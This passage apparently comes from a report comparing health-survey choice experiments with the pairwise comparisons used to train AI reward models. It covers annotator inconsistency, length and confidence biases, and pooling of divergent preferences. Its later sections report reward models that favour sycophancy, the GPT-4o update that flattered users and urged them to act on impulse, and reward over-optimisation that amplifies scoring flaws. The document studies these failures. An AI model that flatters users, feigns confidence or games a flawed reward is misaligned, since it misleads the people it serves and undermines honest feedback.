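Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions change only how people express their values. This is convincing in the driving game, because everyone had learned the same point values. "Which path do you prefer?" can mean "which path scored more?" or "which was better driving?", so two people with the same values can answer differently. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was still a mistake. Training a reward model on a mixture of both kinds of answer makes the disagreement look like weak preference. On this view, specifying the question is as legitimate as replacing "three-monthly" with "one every 3 months".

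Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference on contested topics and build one from whatever the question brings to mind. In those cases, there would be no underlying value for a better question to uncover. For example, a chatbot's neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model can look balanced or evasive. If the instructions praise balance, annotators will agree with each other more, but they may just be following the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite research in which annotators who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

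The game also partly supports the sceptics. Training people in partial return made their answers fit that rule much better, but the rewards learned from those answers were worse than the control group's, so a closer fit did not mean a more accurate result. The researchers attribute the poor result to a technical weakness of the rule, which can leave the true rewards undetermined. In the second game, untrained people also followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return, so training annotators in partial return, the simpler rule, may pull them away from how they naturally judge.

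The two sides partly agree, because Ghafouri and colleagues also want better questions. They point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third, and argue that developers should fix such questions before treating the disagreement as a difference in values. Developers can clarify the question by telling annotators which of these meanings to judge. But if they also tell annotators how to weigh accuracy against kindness, the labels will partly record the developers' own view. That may be what developers want for safety rules, but not when they want to learn what people value.

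Both kinds of instruction increase agreement between annotators, so a developer can't use agreement to tell them apart. The developer could instead randomly assign annotators to two sets of instructions, train an assistant on each group's labels, and ask people who have seen neither set of instructions which assistant they would rather use. These people should prefer an assistant trained on answers to clearer questions, but instructions that only made annotators agree should give an assistant no advantage.

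## Do people give the same answer twice, and act as they answered?

Even when the wording stays the same, people sometimes change their answers, skip part of a question or pick an option that is worse in every respect. Health economists build checks into their surveys to catch such answers. The results are hard to interpret because the standard choice model predicts a fair number of inconsistent answers even from people whose values never change.

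### The usual checks

The simplest check is to ask the same question again later in the survey. A dominance test offers a choice in which one option is worse on some attributes and better on none. A transitivity test checks whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Researchers also look for people who always choose whichever option is best on one attribute, such as the shortest wait, and for people who answer with the same letter every time.

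*The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* (2019) gathered results from a free program that runs such tests. Of the 67 researchers invited, 21 took part, contributing 55 datasets. Those with tidy data may have been more willing to share it. Repeated questions had the highest failure rate, while the three datasets with a transitivity test showed no failures.

Dominance failures are usually less common. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 experiments published in 2015, of which 28 included a dominance test. In the 14 studies that reported figures, between 0% and 21% of people chose the worse option. The rate exceeded 10% in only one study, whose test was faulty because neither option was better in every respect.

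### How many failures to expect

Under random utility theory, a person with stable values still sometimes picks the option she likes less. If she picks her favourite of two options 73% of the time, she will give different answers to a repeated question 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on choice experiments, therefore warns that an inconsistent repeat doesn't violate the theory.

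In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, only 57.9% of repeated choices matched. This is about the rate expected if each participant had a 70% chance of picking her favourite of two options each time. The share choosing each option hardly changed between the two rounds, so the totals alone would not have shown how often individuals changed their answers.

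Random errors also produce cycles. Suppose treatments A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. In the logit model, the chance that someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or 6.4%. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, also 6.4%, so about 13% of people with perfectly ordered values would contradict themselves. The two cycles are equally likely in this model whatever the scores, so a real violation of transitivity should make one more common than the other. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* looked for this imbalance in students' choices between health states, using options balanced so that errors were unlikely to cause it. It found no significant imbalance and few people who violated transitivity, though it used only a few health states.

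The same reasoning applies to dominance tests. With the weights from the earlier treatment example, a drug that works for 70% of patients with a 2% risk scores 0.7 higher than one that works for 60% with a 4% risk. The model predicts that 33% of people will choose the worse drug. If the better drug has the best level of every attribute in that example and the worse drug has the worst, the gap is 2.7 and the prediction falls to 6%.

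Tervonen and colleagues compared observed failures with the logit model's predictions for 14 dominance tests. Significantly fewer people failed than predicted in seven tests, and significantly more failed in two. In the other five, the failures matched the prediction. The model probably overstates mistakes on obvious questions because it assumes the same amount of random error in every question. A bad survey can also pass this comparison. If a design is so poor that all the estimated weights are close to zero, the model predicts that nearly half of respondents will fail, so almost any result looks acceptable. In one of the studies, the predicted failure rate was 49% even for the most lopsided pair its levels allowed.

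### Failures with a reason

Some people who fail a check understand what they are choosing. In *Guidance or Misdirection?*, Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026) surveyed 626 American patients with heart failure. A training question offered two implantable devices, both with risks and no benefits, or no device, and 340 patients (54%) chose a device. The survey then told a random half of these patients that the device would not improve their daily activities and could kill them or cause complications, and let them choose again. Of these 170 patients, 71% still chose a device.

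Carelessness can't easily explain that. In six interviews before the survey, three people had also picked a device, but they called it a mistake when the interviewer asked. Many survey respondents seem to have valued having a device, apart from its listed features. They may have preferred doing something to doing nothing, or assumed that nobody would offer a useless implant.

The warning also affected later answers. The predicted chance of choosing no device rose from 10% to 18%, and choices became about 25% less consistent. Genie and colleagues had expected feedback to make people more consistent. In their latent class model, feedback had no detectable effect on consistency in the largest class, reduced it in a class especially sensitive to risk, and increased it in a class that disliked devices. This analysis covers only people who had failed the test, but it is a good reason not to assume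 that correcting respondents improves the data.

MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, asked people who failed checks to explain their answers. Of 201 respondents, 34 failed at least one check, and roughly 40% of those gave reasons other than ignoring attributes or taking shortcuts. The researchers suggest calling failures "unexpected responses" and investigating them.

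Always choosing the option that is better on one attribute is just as ambiguous. Suppose one point of side-effect risk matters as much to a woman as ten points of effectiveness. If the drugs in a survey always differ by at least four points of risk and never by more than 30 points of effectiveness, she will choose the safer drug every time, even though she considers both attributes. Another woman may make the same choices because she read only the line about risk. Economists call ignoring an attribute "attribute non-attendance". Researchers either ask people which attributes they ignored or infer this from a latent class model in which the weight on an attribute is zero for some classes.

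Iles and Rose (2014), in *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country*, used both efficient and orthogonal designs because neither had proved better. They asked 623 villagers in northern India, nearly half of them illiterate, whom they would see about a fever. Respondents ignored more attributes in tasks from the efficient design, and the difference was larger among those who couldn't read. The efficient design still performed better statistically after the researchers allowed for the ignored attributes.

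### What deletion does to the sample

In 46% of the studies with a dominance test that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed, researchers excluded people for failing it. Tervonen and colleagues object that people with poor numeracy or health literacy may fail more often, so excluding those who fail would make the sample less like the population. The remaining answers look more consistent but may be a worse guide to what patients want. In the heart-failure survey, excluding everyone who failed would have removed most of the sample, including many of the people keenest on devices.

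Deleting people who change their answers also makes opinions look firmer than they are. Suppose half the respondents pick their favourite of two options 95% of the time, and the other half, who find the options nearly equal, pick it 60% of the time. On a repeated question, 90% of the first group and 52% of the second give the same answer twice. If the researcher keeps only the people who repeat their answer, the first group grows from 50% to 64% of the sample, even though nobody in the second group did anything wrong.

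Excluding people who fail a check often has little effect on the results. Ten studies in the review compared results with and without the excluded people, and none found that exclusion made a material difference. In *Japanese value set for the Functional Assessment of Cancer Therapy Eight Dimension*, 78 of 2,320 people chose A every time or B every time, and removing them changed no weight by more than 0.003. These results suggest that excluding people does little harm when few fail, but also achieves little.

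Many researchers now keep the answers of people who fail consistency checks. *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* kept the 3% to 8% of trainees who chose a dominated job, because they may have followed a legitimate rule. But fitting one set of weights to everyone can distort the results. When MacDonald and colleagues separated out people who seemed to decide by a single attribute, two of the remaining weights differed significantly from those in the model with one set of weights. They also found that no single cut-off identifies these people. Depending on the attribute, a person had to follow it in eight to ten choices before the model gave a 50% chance that she was deciding by it alone.

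*The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (2022) tested both kinds of check in four new surveys and found them unreliable for screening. The checks also use up questions that could have measured trade-offs. A statistic called root likelihood did better in all but one scenario and needs no extra questions. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the fitted model gave to a person's actual choices. If the model gave her three choices 90%, 80% and 70%, her score is the cube root of their product, or about 0.80. Someone guessing between two options would score about 0.5 or lower. A thoughtful person may still score low if the model describes her values badly, so it seems wiser to give her answers less weight than to delete them. The child-health study described earlier removed bots, which raises no such objection.

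### Asking again days or weeks later

Repeating a question within one survey tests little more than attention and memory. Retesting people after a longer gap gives them time to forget their first answers or change their minds. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer when asked again whether they would have a test, but only 25 of 43 chose the same payment band and 14 of 42 named the same amount. The yes-or-no question was easy because almost everyone wanted testing, but most people had probably never thought about what a test was worth to them in money.

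Health values also vary over time. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* describes a study by Shiell and colleagues in which 92 Australians answered standard gamble and time trade-off questions three times over five weeks. The reliability coefficient was 0.55, where 1 would mean that all the variation in answers came from lasting differences between people. A few people's values changed a great deal, but the group's average hardly moved. The inconsistency therefore matters less for national health policy than for a doctor trying to learn what one patient wants.

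### The same kidney, ten times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether moral choices are any more stable. Participants answered 60 questions in each of ten sessions over two weeks, each time deciding which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

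In the second and larger of two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their number of elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, their weight and the hours they would be able to work afterwards. One repeated question asked participants to choose between an underweight patient who would gain 10 years, had one dependent and had waited five years, and an obese patient who would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years and would be able to work longer hours. Participants chose the underweight patient 53% of the time.

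For each question, the researchers found the patient that a participant chose more often, then counted how often she chose the other one. The results for the 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions were:

| Type of repeated question | Choices that went against the person's usual answer |
|---|---|
| Three on which nearly everyone agreed | 0.4% to 1.0% |
| Three that divided people | 12% to 14% |

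In the smaller study, with 19 people, participants departed from their own majority answer 10% of the time on the one question that clearly divided them. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, but its results and discussion give 10% to 15%. Comparing each answer with the person's own majority makes people look more consistent than a simple retest would. The reported averages and spreads imply that two answers from the same person to a divisive question would differ roughly one time in five. This is similar to earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of people changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

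People were more likely to give inconsistent answers when the two patients were close in their own estimated scores, as random utility theory predicts, and this closeness was the best predictor of inconsistency. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because on the three divisive questions people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair described above). The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain much either, since one of the near-unanimous questions also had five differences.

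Boerstler and colleagues then asked what a developer would learn from a single session. They trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the researchers trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, up to ten times as much data, which makes those models less noisy.

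A better benchmark is an artificial participant who followed one fixed rule without error. Models from its separate sessions agreed on 89% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions (11 of 20 percentage points) would therefore arise because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule precisely. The researchers take the rest as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But random errors around a fixed set of weights could also produce a gap, because the benchmark participant made none.

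For clear-cut questions, one sitting is probably enough. But a model learns where a person draws the line mostly from close decisions, which are the least stable. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating hard questions on different days when the stakes are high. They also point out that someone who wavers because she finds two patients equally deserving may have a stable view. The choice still matters to the patients, so a system built on her answers should record the tie instead of whichever choice she made that day.

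Pooling many people's answers cancels much of this wavering, but a 53% majority among 52 people could still easily be due to who took part. The participants were also mostly American and had nothing at stake. Doctors or patients on the waiting list might waver less, or over different questions.

### Careless answers that look like different values

The scale parameter allows for such wavering, but it can also make comparisons between groups misleading. Suppose patients and caregivers would accept the same trade-offs, but patients choose twice as consistently. As in the earlier treatment example, the patients' weights will all be twice as large, and someone who compares the two groups' weights will wrongly conclude that patients care twice as much about side effects.

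*Taste or Scale?* (*Medical Decision Making*, 2026) demonstrates the problem by simulating 500 patients and 500 caregivers who choose between cancer treatments. Both groups have the same preferences but different scales. When each group was modeled separately, side effects were significant at the 1% level for patients but only at the 10% level for caregivers. A careless reader could conclude that caregivers hardly mind side effects.

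The paper then applies a test by Swait and Louviere. The analyst fits one model to both groups, multiplying all of one group's weights by whichever single factor gives the best fit. If separate models fit hardly any better, as in the simulation (p > 0.1), the groups probably share the same values. The analyst then sets the factor to 1, which forces the scales to be equal. In the simulation, this made the fit much worse (p < 0.001), so the test correctly attributed the difference between the groups to consistency.

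Another remedy is to compare ratios, since the scale cancels, but this can be imprecise. The paper also compared how much the two groups would pay for each improvement. The estimates for an extra month of life differed by about $8,000 (p = 0.054), which was nearly a false positive because the true difference was zero.

Real carelessness does more than change the scale. If 20% of people click at random, the 73% majority for a gap of 1 falls to 68%, which looks like a gap of 0.78, and the 95% majority for a gap of 3 falls to 86%, which looks like a gap of 1.8. The ratio between the gaps falls from 3 to 1 to 2.4 to 1, and multiplying both by the same factor can't restore it. People who read only the first attribute distort the ratios even more. The Swait–Louviere test can show that two groups differ in more than scale, but not whether the remaining difference is in values or attention. Any disagreement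 between careful and hurried annotators of AI answers is ambiguous in the same way.

### From answers to behaviour

People can answer consistently and still act differently in real life. Economists call the difference between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. To measure it, researchers use a choice experiment to predict whether each person will take up a real option, such as a vaccine, and then check whether they did.

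Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled six such studies. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooled ten. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| | 2018 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for people who took up the option | 88% (81–92%) | 89% (77–95%) |
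| Correct predictions for people who declined it | 34% (23–46%) | 52% (32–72%) |
| Overall accuracy score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Random guessing could also produce the 89% figure. A forecaster who predicted acceptance for a random 89% of people would be right about 89% of those who accepted, but only 11% of those who declined. The experiments improved on this by correctly predicting 52% of decliners. Predictions for decliners seem to have improved since 2018, though the confidence intervals overlap and the two reviews probably share several studies.

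Errors of this kind make new services look too popular. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would really use a clinic. At the 2025 rates, the experiment would predict 72 users, made up of 53 of those 60 people and 19 of the other 40. If only 10 people would really use it, the experiment would predict 52 users, made up of 9 of those 10 and 43 of the other 90. A planner who relied on that prediction would build a clinic five times too large. The accuracy rates might differ for such an unpopular service, but false acceptances matter most when real uptake is low.

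Quaife and colleagues list several possible causes of hypothetical bias. The survey may leave out something that matters in the real choice, people may not have formed a preference yet, or they may exaggerate to influence a policy. Saying yes in a survey also requires no appointment, journey or payment. Reviews of willingness-to-pay surveys, mostly from outside health, found median biases of 25% to 300%.

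One remedy is "cheap talk", a script that warns people about the bias and asks them to choose as they really would. Another is to convince them that their answers will affect a real decision. Quaife and colleagues describe the results of such efforts as mixed, and Genie and colleagues cite evidence that cheap talk scripts can also change the trade-offs people make.

In the 2025 review, experiments about prevention were better than those about treatment at identifying people who would take up an option. Experiments in clinical settings were better at identifying people who would decline, perhaps because the decision felt more real there. Models also predicted decliners better when they let people differ in consistency, values and general readiness to say no. This fits the pattern of errors, since a model that assumes everyone is equally reluctant will miss people who turn down almost anything.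 With only ten studies, Zhang and colleagues could not separate these influences with much confidence.

The accuracy figures may also be too high. Quaife and colleagues note that researchers often learned what only some of their respondents had done. Clinic records, for example, are a better guide to who came than to who decided not to. If people who took up an option were easier to trace, this would inflate the figures. For many moral questions, there is no behavior to compare with people's answers, because members of the public never make the decisions involved, such as who receives a kidney.

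## What goes wrong when pairwise comparisons train a reward model?

Health economists usually pass the weights from a survey to a separate decision-maker. AI developers train an assistant to score highly on the reward model, so a flaw in the comparisons or the reward model can affect everything the assistant writes.

### Features that travel together

Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, but in every pair they see, the more accurate answer is also 100 words longer. A reward model can then fit their choices by putting all its weight on either accuracy or length. More labels of the same kind won't separate the two weights, for the same reason that the single treatment question had a determinant of zero. But during optimisation the assistant can write long answers that aren't accurate, and a reward model that relies on length will score them highly. In real data, accuracy and length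 are only partly correlated, so the reward model tends to put some weight on each.

The best-known problem is length bias. By 2024, several groups had shown that reward models gave longer answers higher scores and that assistants trained with those models became wordier. Recent findings are more mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected.

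Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. For each question they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer nearly three times as long. The oldest reward model often preferred the long correct answer to the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the correct and wrong answers were of similar length. Several newer models sometimes preferred the short wrong answer to the long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

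Confident wording has a similar effect. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, so an assistant trained on their scores would learn to sound confident even when it is uncertain.

The reward models were also sycophantic, favouring agreement with the user even when the user was wrong. Fein and colleagues tested each model only on questions it could answer correctly, after adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured agreement with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

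### Do annotators prefer flattery?

Sharma and colleagues (2024) reported that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Many researchers concluded that human feedback teaches models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three sets of human comparisons. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was correct. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items.

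The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
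| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. That weakens the idea that people simply like flattery. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is worrying. People on that platform vote on answers to their own prompts, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that people who do this may reward their own misconceptions more than independent annotators would. The figure fits their conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions to annotators.

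Removing obviously sycophantic examples may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preference data that made a model more sycophantic even though the chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). The signal seems to be spread thinly over many examples.

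Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on grades from an automated judge. Instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with instructions that downplayed those values.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which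 had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The ratings were not pairwise comparisons, so this case is only indirect evidence about that method. It does show that collecting more of the same feedback may not expose sycophancy, because the users who gave the feedback were pleased with the answers.

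### Removing one bias can add another

Subtracting points for length to counter length bias can make a model more confident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this while training a small Llama model, and its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). Its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The penalty probably discourages hedging, because hedging makes answers longer.

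A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can show whether the correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. This is because optimisation produces new answers with a different mix of features. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward model first, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published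 studies of corrections that they reviewed reported enough to show that a bias had gone.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model by changing its internal features. They average these features over long correct answers and over short correct answers, then remove the difference between the two averages from the features of every answer the model scores. This reduced length bias and lowered accuracy on a general test only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

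Choice surveys largely avoid this fault because researchers vary the attributes independently, or nearly so. It still occurs when the survey leaves out an attribute people care about. With free text, it is much harder to change an answer's length or tone without changing something else.

### Do annotators disagree by mistake?

People who judge AI answers often disagree. *SocialArena* (2026) had three annotators choose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% if they had guessed, and all three differed on 8%, compared with 38% if they had guessed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time.

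The standard reward model treats disagreement as random error around one true score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) questioned this in *Diverging Preferences* after examining the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, meaning that they preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference.

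The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted likely reasons for the disagreement, often more than one per pair. Answer length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, so a small average preference for longer answers can hide opposite tastes. An ambiguous prompt was a factor in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

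Even when annotators have plausible reasons to disagree, they may not give the same verdicts again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again 59% of the time. If three people shared the same values but each repeated their own choices only 68% of the time, all three would agree on just 52% of comparisons. Random error could therefore account for a large part of the disagreement in datasets like these.

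The test involved few people and one kind of task, so the 68% is only a rough guide. The kidney study described earlier supports the same conclusion, since models of one person's answers from different sessions often differed. Both explanations are probably partly right, and developers can find out how much each contributes only by asking the same annotators again.

Reward models' scores don't reflect much of this disagreement. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, one leading reward model gave the answer it scored higher a 76% chance of winning on average, compared with 84% where annotators agreed on a winner. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, which made them better at identifying divisive pairs. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies a similar idea to automated judges, training them to predict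 how human judgments would be distributed.

### Pooling people with different aims

If the disagreement does reflect different values, the reward model has to combine them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions she followed.

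Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% strongly prefer B. On a common scale, the majority values A at 1 and B at 0, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 5. A's average value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and B's is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If everyone always chooses their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores A higher by ln(60/40) = 0.41.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a realistic version of this problem. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which seriously harms the minority who need them.

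The result changes if people's choices are inconsistent. Under the logistic formula, the majority's gap of 1 means that they choose A only 73% of the time, while the minority choose B more than 99% of the time. B then wins 56% of comparisons overall. Because of this inconsistency, the data partly reflect how strong people's preferences are, though not reliably.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data covering all pairs equally, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. With more than two answers, the model can therefore rank one answer above another that most people prefer.

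Suppose the majority rank three answers A, B, C and the minority rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted model now ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, although the true share is still 40%. Adding an answer that everyone considers worse than B has reversed the order of A and B, so the ranking depends partly on which answers the developer included. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely placed C above B, A would come first again.

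Annotators judged some pairs in Anthropic's dataset for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so the dataset contains a known hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

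Their remedy was again to predict a range of scores for each answer, then judge the answer by a score near the bottom of that range. This cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method suits safety, but for other questions it comes close to letting the harshest critics veto an answer.

Later work examined how much pooling lowers average utility and what data would help. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) divides the best achievable average utility by the average a method achieves. In the example with two answers and firm choices, this ratio is 2 / 0.6, or 3.3. The paper assumes that people choose with some randomness, which allows much stronger guarantees. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single assistant should naturally target the average reward across users. Its approximate method needs at least two labels from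 the same person, and a more accurate one needs a separate reward model for each person, which takes a lot of resources.

Health surveys also pool people who disagree. But researchers record which answers came from the same respondent, so they can model the disagreement with a mixed logit or latent class model. The shared scale from death to full health also gives them an agreed, if debatable, way to compare how strongly different people prefer something. A national set of health values is still an average, so it can serve a minority badly too.

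### When the curve is wrong

A reward model also assumes that its link function, the logistic curve, correctly turns gaps in reward into choice probabilities. Health surveys give some reason to doubt this, since people made fewer mistakes than the curve predicted in half of the dominance tests described earlier.

Hidden context can also distort the curve. Suppose that in each pair, half the annotators lean 1.5 units towards one answer for reasons of their own, the other half lean 1.5 units away from it, and everyone chooses quite consistently. A true gap of 1 then produces a 56% majority, and a gap of 3 produces 99.9%. A logistic model would estimate these gaps as 0.24 and 6.7, which preserves their order but makes the larger gap 28 times the smaller one instead of three times. The optimisation step responds to the size of the gaps, so the assistant would learn the wrong priorities.

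*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) estimates the curve from the data instead of assuming it. As in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method calculates a gap for each pair of answers by comparing the assistant's probabilities with those of the model it started from. It orders the pairs by this gap and fits a curve to the choices, requiring only that the curve never falls as the gap grows. It then adjusts the assistant to make the recorded choices more probable under that curve, and repeats the fitting and adjustment.

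This can work because the gaps between answers add up. If A is 1 unit ahead of B and B is 1 unit ahead of C, then A is 2 units ahead of C, and a curve of the wrong shape will not fit all three pairs. The method therefore needs prompts with at least three answers. It does not determine the unit of reward, so the developer has to decide separately how far the assistant may move from its starting point.

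A second version estimates the curve by smoothing the choices, without requiring it to rise. A third compares pairs with one another instead of estimating the curve. It relies on the principle that the gap in favour of the first answer should be larger in a pair where the first answer won than in one where it lost.

Kallus tested these methods on choices simulated from curves like the one in the example. When the true curve was logistic, all of them did about as well as DPO. As the curve moved away from the logistic, DPO got worse, and the smoothing version held up best. In a small experiment with a language model, the third version was the most stable. That experiment's choices also came from the same programmed curves, so it shows how much harm a wrong link would do but not how wrong the logistic link is for real annotators.

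Most models used in health surveys have the same fault because they also start from the logistic formula. A mixed logit relaxes this assumption, because averaging over people with different weights changes the shape of the overall curve. The methods Kallus adapted also come from economics, and some date from the 1970s and 1980s.

### Preferences that go in circles

Changing the curve doesn't help if the choices don't come from a single ranking. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model trained on these choices gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

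Some researchers have dropped the assumption that each answer has a score. Kallus mentions 2024 work by Munos and colleagues that looks for a game-theoretic equilibrium instead. Such methods use a model that takes two answers and predicts which one people would prefer, so it can represent a cycle. The developer then looks for an assistant that no other assistant would beat more than half the time. In this example, that assistant gives each answer a third of the time. Choosing at random is a reasonable compromise when the answers are poems, but it is an odd way to decide whether to give dangerous advice.

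It is hard to tell how often real annotators' preferences form cycles. A cycle needs at least three answers, and MultiPref has only two per prompt. HelpSteer2 derives preferences from numerical ratings, and one person's ratings can't form a cycle. Random error also produces apparent cycles. The health study described earlier that allowed for such error found few people with truly cyclic preferences, which is mild evidence that cycles within one person are rare. But a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does, and health surveys that fit one set of weights to everyone would miss such a cycle too.

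### Optimising against a flawed score

All these faults get worse when a developer searches hard for high scores, a problem known as reward over-optimisation. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the reward model scores above everything else. If the assistant writes one answer, the user has a 0.1% chance of seeing the trick. If it writes 100 and shows the user the one with the highest score, the chance is 9.5%, and with 1,000 answers it is 63%. The reward model is equally accurate in each case, but choosing the highest score from more answers makes the user more likely to see one it has scored wrongly.

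Training has a similar effect. In theory, it multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose 62% of annotators prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The reward model then learns to give the agreeing answer a reward 0.5 higher. If the assistant agreed 20% of the time before this training, it will agree 29% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 4 and 97% when β is 10.

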